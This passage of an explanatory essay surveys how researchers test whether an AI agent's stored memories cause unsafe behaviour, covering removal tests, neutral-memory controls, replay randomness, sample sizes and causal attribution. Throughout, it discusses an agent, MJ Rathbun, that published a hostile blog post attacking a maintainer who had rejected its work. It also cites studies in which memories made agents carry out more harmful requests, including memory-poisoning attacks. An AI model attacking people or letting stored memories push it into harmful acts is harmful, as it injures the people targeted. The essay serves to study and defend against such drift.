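| Workflows | Qwen3-Next-80B | 78.3% | 77.1% |

The workflow figures do not support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the removal test confirms the danger comes from memory. Their discussion of the test covers only the questions. The models may have been unsafe in the workflows anyway, since the tools return misleading or sensitive information whether or not the agent has memories. The effects of correct and misleading memories may also have cancelled each other out. When Xie and colleagues stored the memories in a more structured system called A-MEM, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 60.2% of first-round workflows, well below its rate with no memories.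 Memories can also make an agent safer, and removing all of them at once measures only their net effect.

The removal test also shows that an agent's unsafe rate can rise without drift, in which the agent gets worse as its mistakes accumulate. Each case has three rounds, and the agent stores its response after each one. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on workflows rose from 77.1% in the first round to 89.2% in the third with memories, and from 78.3% to 89.2% without them. An agent with no memories can't accumulate mistakes, so the later tasks must be harder.

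Comparing two conditions within the same round is safer. In one condition, simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate on the first-round questions was 66% with this feedback and 67% without it. By the third round, the rates were 80% with the feedback and 55% without it. The questions were equally hard in both conditions, so the third-round difference is much better evidence that the accumulated feedback changed the agent's behaviour.

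### Memories of harmless work

Shao and colleagues' coding agent had learned only from ordinary programming. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied the effects of learning from harmless work more thoroughly. Their agents completed harmless tasks on simulated websites or in a simulated household and stored what they had learned. At each later step, the software put the three most relevant memories in the context. The rate at which the agents carried out harmful requests rose by 2 to 14 percentage points in all 21 combinations of seven models and three sets of requests.

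They also checked whether the longer context could explain the rise. They took the memories out and added descriptive detail to the agent's instructions until the whole prompt was as long as before. For one set of harmful web requests, the shares that the agents carried out were:

| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
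| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone doesn't explain these increases. The household results are less clear, because Qwen3-235B's rate rose by 2.6 points with memories and fell by 2.6 points with longer instructions. A change of that size could easily be chance.

Longer instructions are still a poor substitute for a memory, because they sit in a different part of the prompt and don't describe anything the agent has done. An agent that sees three records of itself finishing tasks might become more ready to act, whatever the tasks were. Zhao and colleagues think this is roughly what happened, because the memories showed the agent how to proceed but never when to stop.

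A further experiment gives some evidence for this explanation. In it, the agents also stored memories from 50 harmful tasks. Agents with memories of refusing these tasks carried out far fewer harmful requests than agents with memories of completing them, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks. Both kinds of memory are records of the agent's own past work, so this comparison gives better evidence than the longer instructions did that the content of the memories matters.

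Some of the rise in unsafe outcomes comes from agents becoming more able to cause harm without becoming more willing to, so their values haven't drifted. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which adding memories had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In the household tasks, they attributed between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to formatting. The agent had previously failed because its output was in the wrong format, and the memories showed it the right one. A count of completed harmful tasks can't separate ability from willingness. Counting refusals as well, as Shao and colleagues did, helps to separate them.

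### Measuring against neutral memories

A better design has three conditions. Let $Y_s$ be the rate of bad outcomes with the suspect memories, $Y_n$ the rate with neutral memories of similar length and form, and $Y_0$ the rate with none. Then

$$Y_s - Y_0 = (Y_s - Y_n) + (Y_n - Y_0).$$

A simple removal test measures the left-hand side. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the suspect memories' content, and the second is the effect of having any memories at all. Without the neutral condition, a researcher can't tell how much of the total comes from each effect.

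*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used all three conditions. Its benchmark, MEMDRIFT, contains 105 invented work tasks in which an agent has to choose the settings for a tool. The agent's memories describe the user's private life. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue and choose between a quick and a comprehensive check of the data, and its memories mention that the user likes to skim novels. The user's reading habits have no bearing on the catalogue, so an agent that picks the quick check because of them has made a mistake.

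Each task comes with five or six biased memories, which all reflect one trait such as impatience or thrift, and an equally long and detailed set of mundane ones. Dabas and colleagues ran each condition five times and measured the share of critical settings that changed from the agent's choice without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, this share was 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with mundane ones. Both shares are relative to the choice without memories, so $Y_0$ is zero by definition. The content of the biased memories therefore accounts for 0.33 to 0.78, depending on the model. The mere presence of memories accounts for at most 0.12, and some of that will be ordinary variation between runs.

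The biased memories might have worked through shared vocabulary. The model that wrote them had seen the tool's settings, so a memory might contain the word "quick" when "quick" was also one of the options. To test this, Dabas and colleagues gave each task the biased memories from a different task, choosing pairs with no such words in common. The effect was 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 41% for GPT-5.4, so more than half of that model's original effect depended on a close fit between the memories and the task.

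The effect also persisted when three widely used memory systems selected what to store from simulated conversations. When rewriting the conversations as notes, these systems often dropped the context in which the user had mentioned a preference, so a habit from private life could be retrieved as a general rule.

All these figures describe a worst case, because a language model wrote the tasks and memories and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The results show that irrelevant memories can change what an agent does, and the neutral condition makes this the most convincing demonstration so far. Dabas and colleagues did not try to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

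In ordinary use it is also harder to say which memories are irrelevant. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *ConMem*, use comparisons with and without a memory to decide whether an agent should store it. They invent three future situations: one in which the memory should help, one in which it shouldn't matter, and one in which circumstances have changed and using it would be a mistake. A model answers each with and without the memory, and other models judge whether the memory made the answer better or worse. The method agreed with users' own decisions in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, only modestly better than the 72.2% agreement from storing everything. Averaging its accuracy on memories users wanted to keep with its accuracy on those they didn't gives 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

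### Replacing a history with a better one

A replacement memory of the right length can still affect an agent's behavior. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games for up to 500 rounds. In these games, a player can gain by exploiting the others, but everyone does better if all of them cooperate. Each agent could see a set number of recent rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more of the history. In a two-player trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51.2% of the time when it saw the last two rounds and 9.5% of the time when it saw the last 80. The 18 also include Mistral-7B's much smaller decline in the same game, from 37.8% to 34.8%.

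Showing an agent more rounds changes both the length and the content of its context. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all but the latest two with invented records in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, though it recovered less when they kept more of the real rounds. A long context alone is not enough to stop these agents from cooperating.

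Cooperation may have recovered because the real records had been lowering it or because the invented ones raised it. The invented records showed 78 rounds of unbroken cooperation, which is strong evidence that a partner is trustworthy. Suppose an investigator replaced MJ Rathbun's memory of the rejection with memories of 78 grateful maintainers, and the agent then wrote fewer attacks. This would show that the agent responds to its history, but it would be weak evidence that the rejection had caused the attack, because memories of so much gratitude might reduce attacks whatever their cause.

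Neutral replacement records are hard to design for this kind of game because every record shows either cooperation or its absence. One option would be to fill the 78 places with records from an unrelated game. Another would be to compare the agents with ones that see only the latest two real rounds. If the agents with 78 invented records cooperate more, the invented records themselves are increasing cooperation.

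The effect of a longer history also depends on the model's training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open-weight models at three stages of training. When the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point in base models, which have only learned to predict text. It fell by about 8 points in models further trained on example responses, and by about 11 in models also trained on preferences or rewards.

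Each model in this comparison played copies of itself, so the models differed in their histories as well as their training. The more highly trained models may have reacted more strongly when a partner failed to cooperate, or they may just have failed to cooperate more often and so given each other worse histories to read.

### A neutral memory that wasn't neutral

Tallam's experiments on restoring an agent's self-description show what can go wrong without a good neutral condition. In the first, the score for decisive style was still 5.4 after the restoration, so 0.68 of the shift remained. This ratio depends on the choice of score. The judge also rated thoroughness, which was 7.0 at baseline, 3.8 with the edited description and memories, and only 4.0 after the restoration. By that measure the ratio is

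$$\frac{7.0 - 4.0}{7.0 - 3.8} = 0.94.$$

The change that remained may not have been worrying drift. To create the memories, Tallam sent the agent five messages that explicitly asked for fast, decisive help. One asked it to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". An agent that stores this request and later acts on it is doing what its user wanted. However, the baseline description told the agent not to sacrifice important uncertainty for speed, so the result shows that stored requests can outweigh a self-description.

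It is also unclear whether the edited description affected the result. An agent that kept the baseline description throughout might have stored the same five requests and scored the same 5.4. Tallam did not run this condition, so the experiment can't show that a temporary edit to the description had a lasting effect.

Tallam's follow-up used 50 technical questions and answers as memories, which ruled out the possibility that the memories simply told the agent how to behave. But Tallam had written all 50 in advance, so the edited description could not have influenced them. Once the baseline description was restored, the model's input consisted only of that description, the 50 items and the task, so no effect of the edited description could have persisted.

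Even so, the ratio was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5, based on the distance in meaning from the control's answers. Both exceeded the threshold of 0.30 that Tallam had set beforehand. A high ratio on this measure is therefore not evidence of lasting drift.

The 50 items must have changed the answers by themselves, on top of whatever variation there was between runs. The lengths of the answers show this most clearly:

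| Input | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline description, no memories | 1,580 characters | 1,726 characters |
| Baseline description, 50 items | 575 characters | 1,143 characters |

Tallam attributes this to the models copying the style of the items, which are brief. The follow-up did not include a second text, so it could not test this explanation.

Clearing the memory as well would not have helped, because a full wipe only recreates the control's input. This is a problem for the larger study Tallam planned, in which one measure divides the shift with the 50 items by the shift after clearing everything. The shift after clearing everything should be close to zero, so the ratio will be large whenever the items have any effect, even a temporary one.

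The plan also includes a more useful condition, in which inert filler with the same number of tokens takes the place of the memories. Comparing the agent's real memories with this filler would show whether their content matters. To find out whether the edited description left a trace, Tallam would need a different comparison. Write $D(m)$ for the agent's score for decisive style under the baseline description with memories $m$. Let $m_e$ be the memories the agent forms under the edited description, and $m_b$ the ones it forms from the same conversations under the baseline description. The trace that the edit left through memory is then

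$$D(m_e) - D(m_b).$$

Tallam's 50 items were neutral about decisiveness but not about length. A memory can be neutral only with respect to a particular outcome, and researchers have to check this by measuring that outcome with the neutral memories and with no memories, as Dabas and colleagues did. The stand-in should also match the style of the memory it replaces. Researchers could replace the line "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's file with an equally short, blunt instruction about something unrelated to conflict, such as how to name files. Trying several stand-ins would guard against picking one that happens to affect the outcome.

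### Do newer models behave the same way?

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both tested by Dabas and colleagues. Tallam used small, inexpensive models, and the game experiments used only open-weight ones. In the replays behind DriftGuard, some memories also changed what a more recent agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did. Many of those memories contained deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence about how the model would respond to ordinary notes.

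Newer models are not reliably less affected. On Xie and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers 49.0% of the time in the first round, compared with 88.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also had the lowest unsafe rate with the memories that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year, had the highest. On MEMDRIFT, the content of the biased memories accounted for 74% of the critical settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, close to the top of the range, and 43% for GPT-5.4.

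A model can be safer than another overall but just as sensitive to its memories. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, stored memories raised the share of harmful web requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out from 17% to 23%. Even with memories, it was safer than any of the other models were without them. But its rate rose by about 35% in relative terms, almost exactly the same as GPT-4o's, which rose from 37% to 50%.

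The general finding probably holds for current models, because a model unaffected by its memories would get no benefit from them. The effect sizes don't carry over, so anyone investigating a current agent has to measure them again on the model it runs on.

The instructions that accompany memories also affect how an agent behaves. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of the malicious requests instead of 54.4%. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones, the share of degraded settings fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories. An investigator who replays an agent therefore has to keep the software's original instructions for using memories, since changing even one sentence could alter the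 result.

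## How much does randomness limit what a replay can show?

An agent restored to the same point and run twice, with nothing changed, will often act differently each time. A difference between one edited run and one unedited run is therefore weak evidence of the edit's effect. Researchers can repeat the runs to estimate how often an agent attacks with and without a memory, but this doesn't settle whether the memory caused one particular attack.

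### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support agent starting work on a refund dispute. The agent has a 64% probability of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. In this example, halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

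The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. On a machine the investigator controls, fixing the seed can make a run exactly repeatable. Shah reports that runs did replay exactly on a local model handling one request at a time.

A model running on a shared server can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the same sum can come out slightly differently if the order of the additions changes. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists the type of processor, the driver and the software library as further sources of small differences. It also describes specialised code that gives identical outputs whatever the batch, though this has drawbacks.

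These differences matter mainly when the choice between tokens is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several processors and found a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Long chains of reasoning contain many close choices. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested small models on a mathematics contest with different hardware set-ups. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the batch size, compared with at most 2 points for an ordinary model of the same size.

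Agents turn small differences in text into different actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 software bugs. In ten identical tests at temperature zero, one agent built on Qwen3-32B fixed between 19.8% and 25.2% of the bugs. At lower temperatures, two runs diverged only slightly later. For another model, the median point of divergence moved from the 5th token to the 56th.

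In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The "search" run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the "check" run searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues trace the opposite outcomes to token 94, but two runs can't establish this, because a later step might still have changed either outcome. Showing how much token 94 mattered would require restarting the agent repeatedly from just after it.

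The agent's surroundings add more variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a random seed can't keep a web page or a database unchanged, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists retries, timeouts and tool errors as sources of variation. A company that hosts a model can also change the model's version or how it runs the model without telling users. An investigator who ran all the unedited replays one week and all the edited ones the next could mistake the company's change for an effect of the edit. Alternating edited and unedited replays largely avoids this.

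### Does a restored agent repeat the original run?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so the tool failures were the only source of randomness. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot and let the live run continue. They then loaded each snapshot into a new process with the same seed and compared what happened next with the live run.

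| Comparison | Points that diverged, 5% tool failures | Points that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot and live run, with the random stream's position also restored | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots matched the live state byte for byte, but they did not record how much of the random sequence the live run had already used. Each restored copy therefore started the sequence from the beginning. Because all the copies had the same error, they matched one another, and an investigator who checked only for that would have wrongly concluded that the replay was faithful.

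The seed barely helped the restored runs follow the live one. They diverged from it at 38% and 83% of the points, compared with the about 45% and 84% that Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for runs with unrelated random numbers. Restoring the position in the random number stream removed every divergence. So did rebuilding each state by rerunning the recorded commands from the start, because this used up the same random numbers as the live run.

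The final grades did not differ in any condition, because the script retried each failed call and reached the same result through slightly different steps. This is reassuring if only the outcome of a run matters, but a language model might respond to a failed call by trying something else, a possibility Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test.

They also ran a small check on a hosted model at temperature 1.0. They resent three requests with identical text and the same seed, which gave four pairs of answers, and none of the pairs matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are very few, and the service may have ignored the seed. Even so, anyone investigating an agent on a hosted model should assume that exact replay is unavailable until they show otherwise.

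An investigator can estimate how often an agent attacks without reproducing its exact words. The agent only needs to attack as often in the restored runs as it would have live from the same point. Exact replay is necessary only for following one particular run, for example to see which tool call a different memory would have changed.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an agent attacks in half of its runs whatever it has in memory. Two unchanged runs will then differ half the time:

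$$2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

Suppose an agent attacks in half of its runs, whether or not it has a particular memory. An investigator who runs it once with the memory and once without it has a 25% chance of seeing an attack only in the run with the memory. If the memory instead raises the attack rate from 40% to 60%, the chance of that result is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The result is only 1.44 times as likely when the memory has this effect as when it has none, so it is only weak evidence that the memory matters.

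The usual standard for a larger test has two parts. A memory with no effect should produce a false alarm only 5% of the time, and a real effect of the expected size should show up 80% of the time. To distinguish an attack rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_0$, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

| Attack rate with the memory | Attack rate without it | Runs needed in each condition |
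|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | about 33 |
| 60% | 40% | about 95 |
| 55% | 45% | about 390 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | about 1,570 |

The top row uses the invented figures for the line "Don't stand down" in MJ Rathbun's character file. Detecting an effect that large would take fairly few runs. But one memory among hundreds will often have a small effect, and halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Testing a single memory for a 10-point effect would take about 780 runs in total, more than twice the average number Shen and colleagues used for all the steps of a failed coding run.

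Testing many memories also produces false alarms. If an investigator tests 100 harmless memories at the 5% level, about five will appear to matter. A stricter threshold reduces this number but requires even more runs. The investigator can use fewer runs by screening all the memories with a few runs each and then retesting the most suspicious ones. The retest needs new runs because some memories will have looked suspicious only by chance.

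Benchmark scores have the same problem. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement in a coding agent takes about nine runs of the full 500-task benchmark, yet most researchers run it once. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score on one task, 0.80, but the Qwen model's scores varied so much that its best run was not typical.

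Replay sometimes can't identify a single step as the cause of a failure. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failure from each point in a failed run with its chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small local models, 13 had a point after which failure became much more likely, and 5 came from tasks the agent was likely to fail from the outset. The other 7 were too unstable under replay to classify. Of 50 further runs with deliberately planted mistakes, 23 were unstable. A method required to give a cause for every failure would have given one in these cases too.

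### Subtracting the noise floor

When an investigator compares attack rates, chance raises the difference as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages out over enough runs. Many experiments instead measure how often a decision changed or how far the meaning of an answer moved. Chance can only increase these measures, so they will be above zero even if the edit did nothing, no matter how many runs are done.

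The noise floor is how much unedited runs differ from each other. To measure it, an investigator runs the unedited agent at least twice and compares the results as if one of the runs had been edited. Tallam's experiment with 50 technical questions didn't include this measurement, so an unknown part of the distances it reported is noise.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, subtract the noise floor explicitly. In their main test, GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of selecting data for a small classifier, using records of how each had scored before. Xu and colleagues either swapped the scores between the methods or moved intact records to new positions in the list. They made two separate calls for each version of the history. Write $D_{ce}$ for how often a call with history $c$ and a call with history $e$ led to different choices, and $D_{cc}$ and $D_{ee}$ for how often two calls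 with the same history did. The corrected difference is

$$T = D_{ce} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{cc} + D_{ee}).$$

If an edit has no effect, $T$ is zero on average. Swapping the scores changed the model's decisions, but reordering the intact records did not, so the model was responding to which score belonged to which method.

The size of $T$ is easy to misread. Suppose again that a memory raises the attack rate from 40% to 60%. A run with the memory and a run without it will differ 52% of the time, and two runs of the same kind will differ 48% of the time, so $T$ is only 0.04. For any outcome with two possible values,

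$$T = (p_1 - p_0)^2,$$

which makes a 20-point effect look like a 4-point one. Comparing the two rates directly is better when the outcome is simply whether the agent attacked. The corrected difference is more useful when the agent has many possible actions and the investigator doesn't know in advance which of them the edit will affect.

### Did the memory cause this particular act?

With enough runs, an investigator can establish that a memory raises the attack rate from 40% to 60%. Shambaugh would reasonably want to know whether the memory caused the attack on him, but these rates can't settle that. The agent might have attacked anyway, as it does in 40% of runs without the memory.

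Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the chance that an event would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. They call this the probability of necessity. For an agent's attack it is

$$PN = P(\text{no attack without the memory} \mid \text{memory present, attack happened}).$$

Imagine 100 complete sets of random numbers, each of which settles everything that chance decides in a run. With the memory the agent attacks under 60 of the sets, and without it under 40. Replays reveal these two totals but not how much the two groups overlap, because each ordinary replay draws new numbers. Three possibilities are:

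| Overlap | Attacks only with the memory | Attacks either way | Attacks only without the memory | Never attacks | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20/60 = 1/3 |
| What chance would give | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 | 36/60 = 0.6 |
| None | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60/60 = 1 |

All three rows produce the same attack rates, so no number of ordinary replays can tell them apart. Tian and Pearl prove that the probability lies within these limits:

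$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, it can be anywhere from one third to one. The formula requires that nothing else affects both whether the memory is present and whether the agent attacks. A replay meets this condition because the investigator decides which runs contain the memory.

The agent avoids the attack in 60% of replays without the memory. Using 60% as the answer assumes that the random numbers behind the real attack have no bearing on what the same numbers would have produced without the memory. This is only one of the cases in the table, shown in the middle row.

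If the memory could never prevent an attack, the answer would be exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is often reasonable for a poison, which rarely prevents a death, but it is doubtful for text in a model's context. A note about standing firm might cause an attack in some runs and prevent one in others, by leading the agent to argue its case in the original thread instead of writing a hostile blog post.

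The limits are much narrower when the act is rare without the memory. With the invented rates for "Don't stand down", 30% with the line and 5% without it, the probability of necessity is at least 0.25/0.30, or 83%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a suspected cause to at least double the risk before holding someone responsible, which guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half. The line would pass this test because it raises the rate sixfold, but a memory that raises the rate from 40% to 60% would fail it.

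More detail about the original run can also narrow the limits. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how to use other measured variables for this, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does the same with partial knowledge of what causes what. Suppose a web search returns Shambaugh's blog in half of the runs, whatever the agent has in memory. When the search returns the blog, the agent attacks every time with the memory and 60% of the time without it. When it doesn't, the agent attacks 20% of the time either way. The overall rates are still 60% with the memory and 40% without it, but the upper limit on the probability of necessity falls from 1 to 0.5. If the log shows that the search returned the blog before the real attack, the probability is exactly 0.4. This is another reason to keep full records of what tools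 returned.

### One answer from shared random numbers

An investigator could avoid the limits by running the edited agent with the random numbers from the original run. This would produce a single edited run to compare with the original, and it would either contain an attack or not. The investigator would have to specify how the random numbers determine each token when the edit has changed the probabilities.

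The most popular method is Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible token $t$, the software draws a random number $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value $g_t = -\log(-\log u_t)$. It then picks the token with the largest value of

$$\log p_t + g_t.$$

This procedure selects each token with probability exactly $p_t$. To re-run the agent after an edit, the software keeps the noise values and replaces only the probabilities.

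Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, reused the original sampling noise in two small open-weight models. They store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory. Reusing only the original seed isn't enough when the edited text has a different number of tokens. With the stored noise, the new text stayed closer to the original than it did with ordinary resampling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise on a changed prompt to produce student essays that resemble an original but deserve a different mark.

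*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to work out which noise values could have produced the observed text when nobody recorded them. Many sets of values usually fit, so the replay gives a range of possible texts, each with a probability.

All these answers depend on the choice of sampler. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate this with a choice among four options. Their probabilities are below, with invented actions attached to them:

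| Action after a rejection | Without "Don't stand down" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Apologise | 25% | 0% |
| Wait | 25% | 25% |
| Send a new contribution | 30% | 25% |
| Attack | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the agent ran without the line and waited. A simple sampler places the actions end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and picks the action whose range contains it. In the table's order, "wait" covers 0.25 to 0.50 without the line. With the line, "send a new contribution" covers that range, so the same draw would have made the agent send one. If "attack" comes before "send a new contribution" in the order, the same draw gives an attack. Changing the order doesn't affect how likely the agent is to take each action in ordinary runs, but it reverses the conclusion about what the line would have changed in this run.

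Under Gumbel-max sampling, an outcome can change only to one whose probability rose relative to that of the outcome that occurred, a rule Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. This rules out the new contribution, because adding the line made that action less likely and left the probability of "wait" unchanged. Given only that the agent waited, the method gives a 77% chance that it would still have waited and a 23% chance that it would have attacked.

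The rule is intuitive, but no data can test it, because every correct sampler produces the same frequencies. For a choice with only two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity. With rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule would therefore give one third, the lowest value the limits allow. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge later work arguing that whether the rule is appropriate depends on the application.

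Someone who runs their own model can read the code to see which sampler it uses. The replay's verdict is then a fact about that software, but it still seems a poor basis for blame, because switching to another correct sampler could reverse the verdict without changing how often the agent takes each action.

Long runs are harder still, because the rule applies to single tokens and an attack results from thousands of them. Once the two texts diverge, the noise that originally selected a word in an apology may select an unrelated word in a tool call. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that reusing the noise can mislead even for a single choice. In its example, an agent facing a bear picks option 2, which is to hide. When the bear is replaced with a lion, option 2 is to confront it. Shared noise makes option 2 more likely again, so the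 agent's decision to hide from the bear counts as evidence that it would have confronted the lion. The paper's method instead carries over the meaning of the choice, such as whether it was cautious. This gives more sensible answers, but someone has to decide which aspects of meaning count.

Shared random numbers are safer to use for estimating rates. Each edited and unedited run still has the correct chance of an attack, so the estimated difference is right on average whichever sampler the investigator uses. If the shared numbers make paired runs behave alike, the estimate is also less noisy. In the best case, where an agent that attacks without the memory always attacks in the paired run with it, about 40 pairs could distinguish a 60% attack rate from a 40% one, compared with 95 independent runs in each condition. Sharing random numbers probably reduces the number of runs much less for real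 agents, since Shah notes that it is hard to keep the numbers matched once the contexts diverge.

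## How is credit divided among memories that act together?

Suppose the agent MJ Rathbun attacks whenever its character file contains "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech", or both. If the file contains both and only one is deleted, the agent still attacks, so testing the lines one at a time makes both look harmless.

This is probably common in stateful agents, since the same lesson can end up in several files.

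### Two memories and one attack

Call the two memories A and B, and write $v(S)$ for the outcome when the agent's context contains the set of memories $S$. An attack scores 1 and no attack scores 0. For an agent that behaves randomly, $v(S)$ is the attack rate over many replays. Two simple cases are:

| Memories in the context | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
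| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The leave-one-out effect of A is the change in outcome when an investigator removes A and keeps everything else:

$$v(AB) - v(B).$$

Removing memory A lowers the outcome by 1 − 1 = 0 if either memory alone is enough, and by 1 − 0 = 1 if both are needed. The same is true of B, so the two effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. But in both cases, adding the two memories to an empty context changes the outcome by 1.

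An investigator could instead test each memory alone, by comparing $v(A)$ with $v(\emptyset)$, the outcome with no memories. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide which memories an agent should see. Testing each memory alone has the opposite weakness, because it gives each memory the full credit of 1 when either is enough and 0 when both are needed.

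The Shapley value averages over the orders in which someone could add the memories. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. With two memories there are only two orders. If A goes in before B, A's contribution is $v(A) - v(\emptyset)$, and if it goes in after B, its contribution is $v(AB) - v(B)$. The average is

$$\varphi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(AB) - v(B)].$$

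Memory A's Shapley value is the average of the change it makes when added before B and the change it makes when added after B. If either memory is enough, this is ½(1) + ½(0) = ½. If both are needed, it is ½(0) + ½(1) = ½. B also gets ½ in both cases, so the values add up to 1, the change that the two memories produce together. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is their main attraction.

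But the agent's owner can't tell from a pair of halves what to delete. If either memory is enough for an attack, the owner has to delete both. If both are needed, deleting one will do. The interaction term distinguishes the two cases:

$$I = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset).$$

If either memory alone is enough, $I$ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are needed, $I$ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. A value of zero means the combined effect of the two memories is the sum of their separate effects.

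With two memories, each memory's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out effect and its effect alone, and the interaction is the leave-one-out effect minus the effect alone. In an invented example, an agent attacks in 5% of replays with neither memory, 30% with "Don't stand down" alone, 25% with "Champion Free Speech" alone and 32% with both. The leave-one-out effect of "Don't stand down" is 7 percentage points, its effect alone is 25, its Shapley value is 16 and the interaction is −18. Reporting only the leave-one-out effect would badly understate how much "Don't stand down" can raise the attack rate.

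Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many runs in total as measuring a simple difference with the same margin of error, because the estimate combines four attack rates instead of two.

A Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of deleting the memory. When either memory is enough, A has a Shapley value of ½, but deleting A alone changes nothing. The leave-one-out effect of 0 correctly shows what the agent would have done without A. It is misleading only if the investigator takes it to mean that A is harmless.

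The equal split is also a convention. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) shows this with an example in which credit is divided between a memory and the model. The task is a question with two equally likely answers. A model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whatever is in its memory. A capable model with an empty memory has to guess, so it is also wrong half the time. With the answer in memory, the capable model makes no errors. Whether a developer stores the answer first or improves the model first, the whole gain appears only after the second change. Both orders produce the same system and the same four error rates, so the error rates don't determine how much of the gain to credit to each part.

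### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

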